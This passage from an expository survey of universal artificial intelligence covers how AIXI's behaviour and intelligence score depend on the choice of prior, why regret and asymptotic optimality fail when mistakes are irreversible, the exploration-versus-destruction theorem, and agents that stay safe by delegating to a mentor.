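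Using a smaller class of environments doesn't easily solve the problem. The environment in the proof needs only k + 2 internal states: one for each of the first k steps, one for permanent reward and one for permanent failure. Every policy is therefore also Pareto optimal in the class of all environments with finitely many states, if the agent can't observe the state directly. Pareto optimality rules out some policies only if the class leaves out enough environments like the one in the proof. For example, if the robot knew it was in one of two buildings, and the ramp was faster than the lift in both, always taking the lift would not be Pareto optimal.

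### The dogmatic prior

Under a given prior, most policies don't achieve the highest weighted score, so this criterion is not trivial in the same way. But Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of prior can make almost any behaviour score highest. Their main example is the *dogmatic prior*. It gives every computable environment a positive weight, as a universal prior must, but can be designed to make AIXI follow any given computable policy.

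Suppose the robot's habitual policy, with an expected value of 0.02, is to deliver only to the room next door. We add one environment to an ordinary universal prior. As long as the robot keeps to its habit, the new environment produces observations and rewards with exactly the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture. From the robot's first departure onwards, every reward is 0. We weight the new environment and the ordinary mixture in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number. Here ε is 0.01, so the new environment has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture.

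While the robot keeps to its habit, both predict equally well, so no observation can change the ratio. Suppose the ordinary mixture gives the lift a value of 1, the maximum.

| Choice | Value in the ordinary mixture | Value in the punishing environment | Value under the dogmatic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the habit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Try the lift | 1 | 0 | 0.0099 |

The last figure, (0.01 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 1.01, is below 0.02, so the robot keeps to its habit and faces the same calculation on the next trip. In general, AIXI with this prior follows the habitual policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above ε, so it departs only when it expects almost no reward from the habit.

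The change of prior is small when measured in bits. Every ordinary environment keeps about a hundredth of its old weight, so its program is at most about 7 bits longer on the new reference machine. That increase would raise the limit on errors for Solomonoff's predictor by 7, but it can leave AIXI with a value of 0.02 forever in a building where 1 was available.

Leike and Hutter describe how a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a poor policy in standard problems. If AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, the prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third bit right. That policy earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while guessing by coin toss would earn 1/2. If AIXI must choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts, the prior can keep it playing any one machine that sometimes pays something.

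### The indifference prior

The *indifference prior* makes all policies equally good for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. When the agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, the new reference machine requires every program to begin with a key of m bits. At each step where the key has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment.

In the heaven and hell example with m = 1, every program in which action 1 leads to heaven now has an equally long counterpart in which action 0 does. The same holds for every other environment, so the two actions have the same expected value. With more steps, all sequences of actions tie in the same way, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

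Running the old machine's programs on this one takes m extra bits, or 1,000 bits for an agent that plans for 1,000 steps. If the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, the tie disappears. The indifference prior is therefore easier to dismiss as a curiosity than the dogmatic prior, which takes 7 bits and works over any length of time.

### What happens to the intelligence score

Because Legg-Hutter intelligence is a weighted average over environments, these priors can change the scores almost arbitrarily. Leike and Hutter derive several consequences:

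- An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can have almost the lowest possible score on the ordinary measure. It only needs a habitual policy that is itself close to the lowest score.
- An ordinary AIXI can have almost the lowest score on a rigged measure. Put a weight of 0.999 on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.
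- Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, comes as close as one likes to the highest score under some universal prior.
- Under the indifference prior, every policy has the highest score if only the first m steps count.

Others had seen part of this earlier. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that, for any environment, a reference machine can be chosen so that an agent's value in that environment determines almost its whole score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score mostly reflects simple environments, although almost all environments have shortest programs of more than 100 bits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor on which Legg and Hutter based their weights.

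A high score doesn't require learning either. With γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps have less than 1% of the total weight. A lookup table that contains AIXI's reply to every possible history of up to 44 steps, and repeats one fixed action after that, scores within 0.01 of AIXI. Leike and Hutter use such tables to prove that computable policies can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Nobody could write the table down, but it shows how much the score depends on what is in the agent at the start.

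### Why prediction is not affected

A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicts, so a bad rule in its mixture loses weight each time it does worse than the true rule. An extra 7 bits of bias therefore wears off after a few errors. The punishing environment in the dogmatic prior differs from the ordinary mixture only in its predictions about actions that the agent doesn't take, so the agent never finds out that those predictions are wrong.

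Even under a dogmatic prior, AIXI learns the value of its own policy. The robot that delivers only to the next room will learn accurately that doing so is worth 0.02, but after a million trips it can be as wrong about the lift as it was on the first.

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones can't delay earning rewards for long, so it has to rely on its prior while it still knows little. Laurent Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can't be asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, whichever universal prior it uses.

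### Guarantees that survive

Hutter's theorem about self-optimisation still gives strong results in narrower classes of environments. The most important is the class of *ergodic Markov decision processes*, in which the agent can always get back to any state. Auer and colleagues' regret bound is also for this kind of environment. If a Bayesian agent uses a mixture over this class and its planning horizon keeps growing, its value approaches the best possible value in every environment of the class, whatever positive weights the mixture starts with.

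The growing horizon is essential. Suppose that exploring a building thoroughly takes 200 trips. With a fixed γ of 0.9, the next 200 trips have practically all the weight, so later rewards can never make up for the time the robot spends exploring. Suppose instead that the reward at step t has weight 1/t². At step 1,000 the next 200 trips have about 17% of the remaining weight, and at step 100,000 they have about 0.2%. By that point the robot can start again from scratch and explore everything while losing almost none of the remaining weighted reward, so some policy does well after any history, as the theorem requires. Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in this class if the horizon stays bounded.

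AIXI also succeeds at predicting sequences if it maximizes only the next reward. A dogmatic prior still makes it expect hell if it departs from its habitual policy, but this doesn't deter it when the policy is about to predict wrongly. Suppose the policy predicts every third bit correctly. The agent learns to foresee the policy's errors, and at those steps it expects a reward of about 0 from following the policy, so it has nothing to lose by making the other prediction. An agent with a longer horizon would also count the rewards it expects from following the policy later.

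These results are useful, but their guarantees are relative to a stated class, like those of statistical learning theory. To use them, someone must know in advance that the environment is ergodic, or that actions don't affect what happens later.

### What defenders of AIXI reply

One reply is that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that agents' relative scores can change with the reference machine, and they proposed limiting the machine's complexity. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Joel Veness later tested a version of the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), using randomly sampled programs from a simple machine as environments. The results were sensible, and small modifications of the machine gave similar ones. They were encouraged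 that the first machine they tried had worked, but they granted that, having tried no others, they had only a single data point.

This evidence suggests that bad machines are not widespread, which matters in practice. But it doesn't restore a guarantee, because nobody has proved that simple machines are safe. Leike and Hutter's bounds on interpreter length also suggest that simplicity alone may not exclude the dogmatic prior. Turning an ordinary machine into the dogmatic one requires a description of the habitual policy, a description of ε, and a fixed amount of extra code, and the policy's description is short if the policy is "do nothing". Ruling out such machines requires a definition of what makes a machine natural, and the search for a natural reference machine has so far failed.

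Hutter's other defence is that AIXI is optimal by construction. Statisticians often start with a uniform prior over unknown probabilities, work out the policy with the highest expected reward, and call it optimal without further proof. He argues that AIXI is optimal in the same sense, with a prior based on Occam's razor instead of a uniform one. On this view, a dogmatic AIXI that is 99% sure the lift leads to hell is acting sensibly when it stays away.

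This is correct as a point about rationality, but it gives up the claim to universality. Solomonoff's bound is impressive because people with very different priors can all rely on it in the long run. A policy that is optimal by construction is optimal only for those who share its prior, and almost any policy is optimal under some prior. Leike and Hutter themselves concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. In his thesis, Leike goes a little further, writing that the results seriously challenge Hutter's claim that AIXI is universally optimal.

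### Computable versions

No program can compute AIXI's actions. Leike shows that AIXI isn't even *limit computable*, meaning that no program can keep revising its answer and always settle eventually on the right action. This is because no such program can always determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. A program of this kind can find an action whose value is within ε of the best, but it can't signal when its answer is final.

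Hutter proposed a computable version of AIXI called AIXItl. It searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its own expected reward, then follows the proven program with the highest estimate. It considers programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps, and needs about t × 2^l steps for each action. For programs of up to 100 bits, that is more than 10³⁰ × t steps.

AIXItl is also vulnerable to bad priors, and it has another weakness of its own. Leike constructs a *Gödel prior*, for which the standard axioms of arithmetic can't prove that any program avoids overstating its expected reward. The reference machine searches for a contradiction in those axioms and would report an impossibly high value if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, so the machine behaves like an ordinary one. But the axioms can't prove their own consistency, so AIXItl never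 finds a program that it is allowed to follow.

### Universal agents since 2024

The guarantees in several recent papers still depend on the prior. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) discusses Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them all. If its classes of policies and environments are rich enough, its behaviour converges to AIXI's, so it inherits the highest Legg-Hutter score, which still depends on the reference machine. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces rewards with a utility function over whole histories. It proves that a policy optimal for the chosen mixture exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that differences in the very distant future matter very little. *From AGI to ASI* still treats AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence, but adds that brute-force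 approximations need very rapidly growing computing power to improve steadily.

Other work changes the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists Pareto optimality and self-optimisation among AIXI's attractive properties. It also notes that a bad universal prior can stop AIXI from ever acting optimally, and gives added exploration as the remedy.

Kim and Lee use this approach in an agent called AIQI. For each action, it predicts the total reward over a fixed number of future steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random. They prove that AIQI can meet the long-run standard of strong asymptotic ε-optimality, which AIXI and every other policy without randomness fail to meet when ε is below 1/4. The proof assumes that the hypotheses the agent considers include an accurate account of its own behaviour,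 because future rewards depend on its later actions. This assumption is hard to satisfy.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike 2016) had already proved a long-run guarantee for another agent that explores at random. Such guarantees hold for every universal prior, including dogmatic ones, because the agent keeps trying alternatives that look bad under its prior. Sometimes the prior is correct, and the agent may then be unable to undo the damage.

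## Whether guarantees survive when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent's mistake can lower every later reward, whereas a predictor's wrong guess affects only its score for that round. Guarantees that are sound for prediction can therefore fail for an agent, or hold only in an undesirable sense.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

Hutter's example of heaven and hell, which Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, gives a lower bound on the worst-case regret of every possible agent. In the original building, the robot's left door leads to heaven (reward 1 forever) and its right door leads to hell (reward 0 forever). A mirrored building looks identical from where the robot starts, but its left door leads to hell and its right door leads to heaven.

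Let p be the probability that the robot takes the left door. The best policy earns T over T steps in either building. The robot earns pT on average in the original building and (1 − p)T in the mirrored one, so

regret in the original building = (1 − p)T,

regret in the mirrored building = pT.

These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin achieves this minimum, giving exactly T/2 in both. Sublinear regret is therefore impossible, even for a class of only two environments that the robot knows in full detail.

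After one step the robot knows which building it is in, but it can no longer use that knowledge. A predictor that faces a sequence of either all 1s or all 0s also starts without knowing which it is, but it loses at most one round. Plaut and colleagues describe the general dilemma that an untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it.

### Regret against a recorded sequence

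The expert-advice bounds behind meta-induction hold for every sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent chooses, so they still hold when mistakes cannot be undone. But they score each rival method on the sequence that the learner's own choices produced. If the robot has walked into hell, every action there earns 0, so a rival that always picks the other door outscores the robot only at the first step. The robot's regret is therefore only 1, even though it has lost all future reward.

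Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a different measure for such cases. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t after the actions x₁ to xₜ, and let X₁, X₂, … be the learner's actions. If the rivals are policies that repeat one action y forever, then

ordinary regret = E Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min over y of E Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y),

policy regret = E Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

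Ordinary regret measures how much better the rival would have done by playing y while the environment kept responding to the learner's actions. This makes sense for weather forecasting, because forecasts don't affect the weather, and ordinary regret then equals policy regret. When the environment reacts to the learner, only policy regret measures what the learner would have gained by acting differently from the start.

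Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret. Their proof uses any action y that the learner plays first with some probability p above zero. The loss is 0 in the first round. If the first action was y, the loss is 1 in every later round, and otherwise it stays 0. Over T rounds, the learner loses p(T − 1) on average, while a rival that always plays some other action loses nothing. The learner's ordinary regret is still zero, because all actions have the same loss in each round.

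A learner can reduce its ordinary regret by making every action worse. If one action always causes all actions to incur a loss of 1 in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating it will soon do no worse than its competitors on the recorded sequence of losses. Arora and colleagues remark that this learner has only learned to make its competitors look bad.

A learner can keep incurring avoidable losses even when no action permanently closes off its options. EXP3 is a version of exponential weights for learners that see only the loss of the action they took. Arora and colleagues describe an environment that runs a copy of EXP3 and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that the copy gives it. The probabilities even out, so with ten actions EXP3 keeps losing about 0.1 per round. A player who stuck to any single action would have lost almost nothing per round in the long run, because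 the copy would have moved its probability to other actions.

Sublinear policy regret becomes possible if the environment forgets. Suppose that losses depend only on the current action and the previous m actions. The learner can then divide time into batches, repeat one action throughout each batch, and treat the batch's average loss as a single observation. Earlier choices affect only the first m rounds of a batch. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret with batches of length τ is at most

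τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For example, suppose R(J) = √J, m = 5 and T is a million. Batches of 100 rounds give a bound of 10,000 + 50,000 + 100, or about 0.06 per round. With the best batch length, the bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. This result does not cover heaven and hell, because the effect of the first action never wears off.

### When the agent can always get back

Most of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, give the full version of Auer and colleagues' regret bound for such environments. Its measure of the distance between states is the *diameter*,

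D is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from any state s to any other state s′, using the fastest policy for that trip.

Their algorithm, UCRL2, works by optimism. It estimates the reward and the next state for every state and action, with margins of error, and considers every environment that fits within the margins. It picks the one that promises the highest average reward and follows the best policy for it. When it has doubled its number of trials of some action in some state, it recalculates. Either the optimism is justified and the rewards are high, or the results are disappointing and the new data shrink the margins. With S states and A actions, its regret after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

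34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

The diameter appears in the bound because a bad experiment can take the learner to a poor part of the environment, and the learner may need up to D steps to get back. Some dependence on D is unavoidable, because for any algorithm and any sufficiently large S, A, D and T, Jaksch and colleagues construct an environment where the expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT).

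Suppose the robot's world has three states and two actions, and in one state, a stairwell, the robot stays stuck until a caretaker happens to pass. D is then roughly the average wait. Regret can't exceed T, so the bound is informative only once it falls below T. The table shows when that happens for δ = 0.05.

| Diameter D | Steps until the bound falls below T |
|---|---|
| 10 | 43 million |
| 100 | 5.3 billion |
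| 1,000 | 630 billion |
| infinite (nobody ever comes) | never |

UCRL2 will usually do much better than its bound when D is finite. But the optimism that makes it successful becomes dangerous when D is infinite, because UCRL2 will try any action that might lead to high reward, even if it can't be undone.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an algorithm that assumes Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another distribution. An algorithm that assumes every mistake is reversible, however, may fail catastrophically when some are not, because it ignores that possibility. Assuming reversibility is therefore riskier than most simplifications, as they argue, but it is still reasonable for a simulator or a game with a restart button.

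### Asymptotic optimality

Researchers who wanted guarantees for all computable environments, traps included, turned to a more lenient benchmark. Regret compares an agent with a policy that never made the agent's mistakes. Asymptotic optimality compares it, at every moment, with the best policy from the position it is now in. If h is the history up to time t, the gap at that time is

gap(t) = V*(h) − V(π, h),

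where V* is the highest value that any policy could still attain. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions:

- A policy is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, gap(t) goes to zero with probability 1.
- It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of gap(1), …, gap(t) goes to zero with probability 1.

When the ramp is better, the robot that rechecks the lift on trips 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on fails the strong condition, but its rechecks become so rare that the average gap goes to zero.

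Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In one building, a ramp trip earns 1/2, a lift trip earns 0, and γ is 0.9. A robot about to take the lift three times in a row has a value of at most 1/2 × 0.9³, or about 0.36, so its gap is at least 0.13. A strongly optimal robot can do this only finitely often, so after some trip N it never does it again. A second building is the same until trip N, but after that the third lift trip in a row and every later lift trip earn 1. Because the robot never takes those three trips, it gets the same rewards in both buildings and behaves the same way. Its value in the second building never exceeds 1/2, although 0.81 is always available, so it is not strongly optimal there.

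They also showed that a computable deterministic policy can't even be weakly optimal. As in Putnam's argument, one can build an environment that runs the policy's program and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the policy takes.

Their remaining negative result concerns agents that look further ahead as they age. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the remaining weight at step t lies in the next t steps. To find out whether giving up reward now brings more later, an agent at step 1,000 must experiment for about 1,000 steps, and an agent at step one million for about a million. Experiments then take up a fixed share of the agent's steps, so the average gap can't go to zero.

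### Why AIXI stops exploring

Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* shows that AIXI fails to meet even the weak condition, because it eventually stops experimenting.

Cohen and colleagues give a small example that fits the ramp and the lift. The ramp always earns 1/2. The lift earns 0 until someone repairs it, and 1 from then on. The agent gives weight 1/2 to the possibility that nobody ever will, and weight 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to a repair at step i, for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step 0 there is a 25% chance that the lift already works. With γ = 0.9, trying it once is worth 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from staying on the ramp. Suppose instead that the agent tries the lift at step 100 and it fails. The weight on "never" rises to 102/103, and any further test is worth at most

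(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455.

This is below 0.5, so the agent never tests again. If the repair comes at step 101, the agent will take the ramp forever, even though the lift would earn twice as much.

To argue the general case, Leike supposes that the safe action earns 1/2 and that every experiment leads through a stretch of zero rewards so long that almost no discounted reward lies beyond it. If AIXI experimented infinitely often, its forecasts of its own reward would become accurate, so it would expect almost nothing at the start of late experiments. But the true environment keeps its weight from AIXI's prior, and the safe action is worth 1/2 there. AIXI would therefore always have a policy with an expected value of at least half that weight, and would choose it over the experiment. So AIXI eventually stops experimenting, and it does badly in any environment that changes after its last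 experiment. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

### Agents that keep exploring

An agent can avoid Lattimore and Hutter's main result by choosing at random when to explore. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. The agent explores infinitely often, so there is no trip N after which a building could change without the agent noticing. But before each random draw, exploring is unlikely and becomes less likely over time, so the gap between the agent's expected performance and the best possible can still shrink to zero.

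Simple random exploration isn't enough to succeed in all computable environments, however. If some feature of the building shows up only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, this agent will explore at those steps an average of only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 time over its whole life. The agents that do succeed in all computable environments choose more carefully what to explore.

*BayesExp* runs the most informative experiment whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, and it lowers the threshold over time. Information gain measures how far an experiment would shift the agent's weights on the possible environments. For instance, a test that settles a question on which the weights are 90% and 10% has an expected information gain of 0.47 bits. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so the experiments become rarer.

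An agent using *Thompson sampling* draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights, and acts as if that environment were real for one planning horizon before drawing again. The true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns how good the best policy for that environment is. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it tests the prediction and finds it false.

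*Inq*, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", considers experiments of every length m. At each step, it takes the next action of a given m-step experiment with probability

min(1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain),

where η is a constant. For a three-step experiment this is at most 1/36. Inq draws again at every step, so it can abandon an experiment halfway. This is what gives it the strong guarantee. Thompson sampling commits itself for a whole horizon, and Leike shows that it can find itself partway through a pointless experiment infinitely often, with a gap of at least 0.045 each time if γ is 0.9.

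| Agent | What its designers or later authors proved | Condition on the planning horizon |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | not even weakly optimal | none |
| BayesExp | weakly optimal | grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | expected gap goes to zero | none |
| Inq | strongly optimal | stays bounded |

These results are consistent with the impossibility theorems because BayesExp achieves only weak asymptotic optimality, and excludes the horizons for which even that is unattainable, while Thompson sampling and Inq use randomness. All three explore in ways that a purely reward-maximising Bayesian agent would avoid as wasteful.

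### From a small gap to low regret

An asymptotically optimal agent can still have regret that grows in proportion to time, because the gap ignores whatever the agent lost on the way to its present position. An environment is *recoverable* if an agent could follow the worst possible policy for t steps, then switch to the best one, and lose an amount of value that goes to zero as t grows. Leike showed that in such an environment, any agent whose expected gap goes to zero has sublinear regret, provided its discount weights stay positive, never increase, and give a horizon that grows more slowly than time. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret under these conditions.

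A growing horizon makes a big difference here, as it does in Hutter's theorem on self-optimisation. With a fixed γ, a ten-step detour loses the same share of the remaining discounted reward late in life as early on. If the reward at step t instead has weight e^(−√t)/√t, that share shrinks over time, and every environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, is recoverable. The heaven-and-hell environment is not recoverable under any discounting, because the loss is total and permanent.

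### Why a trapped agent counts as optimal

Once the robot is in hell, its own value and the best attainable value are both 0, so the gap between them is 0. Every policy for the Heaven or Hell problem, including one that always walks into hell, is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal from the second step onwards. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this when they introduced the definition. They thought it was unavoidable for learning in environments with traps, and pointed out that "probably approximately correct" bounds for such environments have the same feature.

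Plaut and colleagues object that such a standard allows catastrophic errors as long as the agent does its best afterwards. This is a sound objection to using asymptotic optimality as a safety guarantee. But the standard is lenient because the Heaven or Hell problem rules out anything stricter without further assumptions. One might hope that an agent that meets the standard would at least be no more likely than others to end up in a trap.

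### The theorem on exploration and destruction

In his thesis, Leike had already warned against this hope. He wrote that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal, a formulation he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. To be asymptotically optimal, the agent has to explore the traps, because any of them might contain hidden treasure. Cohen and colleagues made this a theorem in their 2020 paper. As a child, one of them had wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

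The theorem applies to any event that stays *accessible*, which means that

- a situation that a computer program can recognise keeps recurring, and
- some computable plan of k steps, if the agent starts it in that situation, brings the event about with probability at least ε, for a fixed ε above zero.

It also assumes "No Heaven" in the true environment, meaning that the agent's value does not repeatedly come arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may still get the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of its planning horizon. Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

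Suppose the event is the agent's destruction. Then either the agent is destroyed, or after some time it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, even on purpose. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second case "incapacitated". They compare this to psychiatric hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction.

The main step of the proof is a lemma that such an agent tries everything. Suppose the robot keeps passing a red button but never presses it again after the seventh time.

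1. Consider a second environment that is identical to the real one until the eighth press. After the eighth press, every reward is 1 forever. A program can compute this environment if one can compute the real one, so it belongs to the class.
2. The robot never presses an eighth time, so its history is the same in both environments.
3. Whenever it passes the button in the second environment, the best attainable value is 1. By the No Heaven assumption, its own value stays below 1 by some margin.
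4. The gap therefore fails to go to zero in the second environment, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality.

The same argument works for any number of presses, so the robot must press the button infinitely often. Induction on plan length extends this from single actions to any finite plan. If a plan destroys the robot with probability at least ε each time it is tried, the robot's chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.001, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000.

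For weakly optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result in which the dangerous situation must recur in a positive share of time steps. They add that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even without the No Heaven assumption.

### Objections to the theorem

The theorem's proof relies on environments in which some harmful action suddenly and permanently becomes beneficial. Some readers have objected that preparing for such possibilities is absurd, since people don't jump off roofs to check whether the laws of physics have changed. But excluding all of these environments means assuming that no dangerous and untested action has a large hidden benefit. This is easy to accept for jumping off roofs and much harder for a new drug or a risky experiment, where the benefit is sometimes real. The objection therefore shows that an agent can be safer if it knows more at the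 start, which is compatible with the theorem.

A related reply is that some exploration is safe. Someone who tries a new dish may not know whether it will taste good but can be confident that it isn't poisonous. An agent with a reliable model of what causes permanent harm could limit itself to such experiments. It would give up asymptotic optimality because it would leave some plans untried. Its safety would also depend on the accuracy of the model.

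The proof does not fully justify the word "incapacitated". Suppose the building's owners keep adding railings, so that the chance of a fatal fall on the nth attempt is at most 0.001/2ⁿ, whatever the robot does. Then no fixed ε applies, and destruction is inaccessible in the technical sense, yet the robot survives with a probability above 99.8% without losing any useful ability. Cohen and colleagues are probably right that an agent with wide powers in the real world can nearly always find a way to destroy itself, but that is an empirical judgement and not part of the theorem.

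The theorem also doesn't specify when an asymptotically optimal agent will run its dangerous experiments. The agent may put them off for longer than anyone plans to run it, just as it may put off good performance. Still, the theorem shows that asymptotic optimality can't be the reason to trust an agent around persistent hazards.

The most natural alternative is to return to a Bayesian agent such as AIXI, which may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable behaviour. But how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and a dogmatic prior can justify almost any behaviour, from never leaving the charging station to opening the wrong door at once. Cohen and colleagues propose that the agent leave exploration to a mentor and aim to do at least as well as the mentor.

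## Safety guarantees for agents that can ask for help

In the Heaven or Hell problem, no agent can find out which door is safe without risking the other. A person who knows the building could show the agent the safe door. Several researchers have used this idea to prove guarantees for agents that can consult a mentor, which may be a human or another program. Much of what people know about danger is intuitive and hard to specify formally, so these agents learn it by watching the mentor. Their regret can be low even when some mistakes are irreversible, if the mentor is good enough and the agent can tell when it needs help.

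### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, was apparently the first to prove a regret bound for an agent that can ask for help. In each round the agent either acts or delegates to a mentor, who acts in its place while the agent observes the action and the result. There are finitely many states and actions. The agent knows how rewarding each state is, but not which actions lead to which states.

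The agent starts with N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the mentor's habits. Under every hypothesis, the mentor must meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that lowers the value still attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
- It takes an action that is best in the long run with probability greater than some fixed ε.

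The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. Give all hypotheses equal weight.
2. Draw one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, and plan to follow its best policy for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Before each action, check every hypothesis still under consideration. If the mentor would sometimes take this action in this state under all of them, take it. Otherwise, delegate.
4. After each round, update the weights by Bayes' rule and discard any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η. When the fixed number of rounds is over, go back to step 2.

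The check in step 3 keeps the agent out of traps. As long as the agent has not discarded the true hypothesis, the check allows only actions that the real mentor might take, and the real mentor never enters a trap. The probability that the agent discards the true hypothesis is below ηN.

Suppose the delivery robot faces the two doors and has one hypothesis for each building. Under both hypotheses, the mentor always takes the door to heaven. Whichever door the robot plans to take, the mentor would never take it under one of the hypotheses, so the robot delegates. The mentor steers it through the left door, and the robot then knows which building it is in.

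The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so it always learns something from the mentor's action. Kosoy proves that each delegation yields, on average, information at least proportional to ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most a constant times ln N/(ηε).

With suitable settings, the agent's value falls short of the best possible value by at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If γ is 1 − 10⁻⁸, so that the agent plans over roughly 100 million steps, these factors are 0.01 and 100. This shortfall, called regret, therefore approaches zero as the agent becomes more far-sighted. Each value of γ requires different settings, so the result does not show that a single agent's regret vanishes over time. More far-sighted agents use a smaller η, which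 makes them more cautious.

The benchmark here is the best possible policy, and the agent can do much better than its mentor. Suppose the ramp and the lift are both safe and the lift is faster, but the porter takes the lift only once in 20 trips. A robot that always delegated would be as slow as the porter, but Kosoy's agent learns that the lift is safe and then takes it every time.

The bound's main weakness is its constant, which grows as N^(3/2). With 1,000 hypotheses the constant is at least about 32,000, so the bound guarantees nothing until the agent plans over about 10¹⁸ steps. A thousand hypotheses is also very few if each one has to describe a whole building and a person's behaviour in it.

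Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, studied a learner that asks for another kind of help. It specifies a policy and requests a rollout, a demonstration of what would happen if it followed that policy. In a large class of environments with irreversible actions, the learner's regret grows as √T over T steps, while the rollouts take about log T steps in total. Ignoring constants, 100 million steps would give a regret of 10,000 and require about 18 steps of rollout. The helper doesn't need to judge what is safe, but it must be able to show the consequences of a policy without causing them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the bound also depends on how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case both the regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion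 to T.

### Acting alone only in familiar situations

These results assume finitely many states, but a robot with a camera will probably never see exactly the same image twice. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and instead assume that similar states call for similar precautions.

They describe a state s by n numbers, such as the slope and wetness of the floor. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s does not cause a catastrophe, and let m(s) be the mentor's action in s. *Local generalization* means that for some number L and any two states s and s′,

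|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

If the robot is in s and copies what the mentor did in s′, the extra risk is at most L times the distance between s and s′. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.01, the extra risk is at most 0.5%. In the paper's medical example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer.

At each step, the agent does the following:

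1. A default learner, which tries to predict the mentor, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through its records for a state within distance ρ of the present one in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If there is no such record, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and records the state and the action.
4. If there is one, it takes the proposed action. It still asks at random from time to time, to train the default learner.

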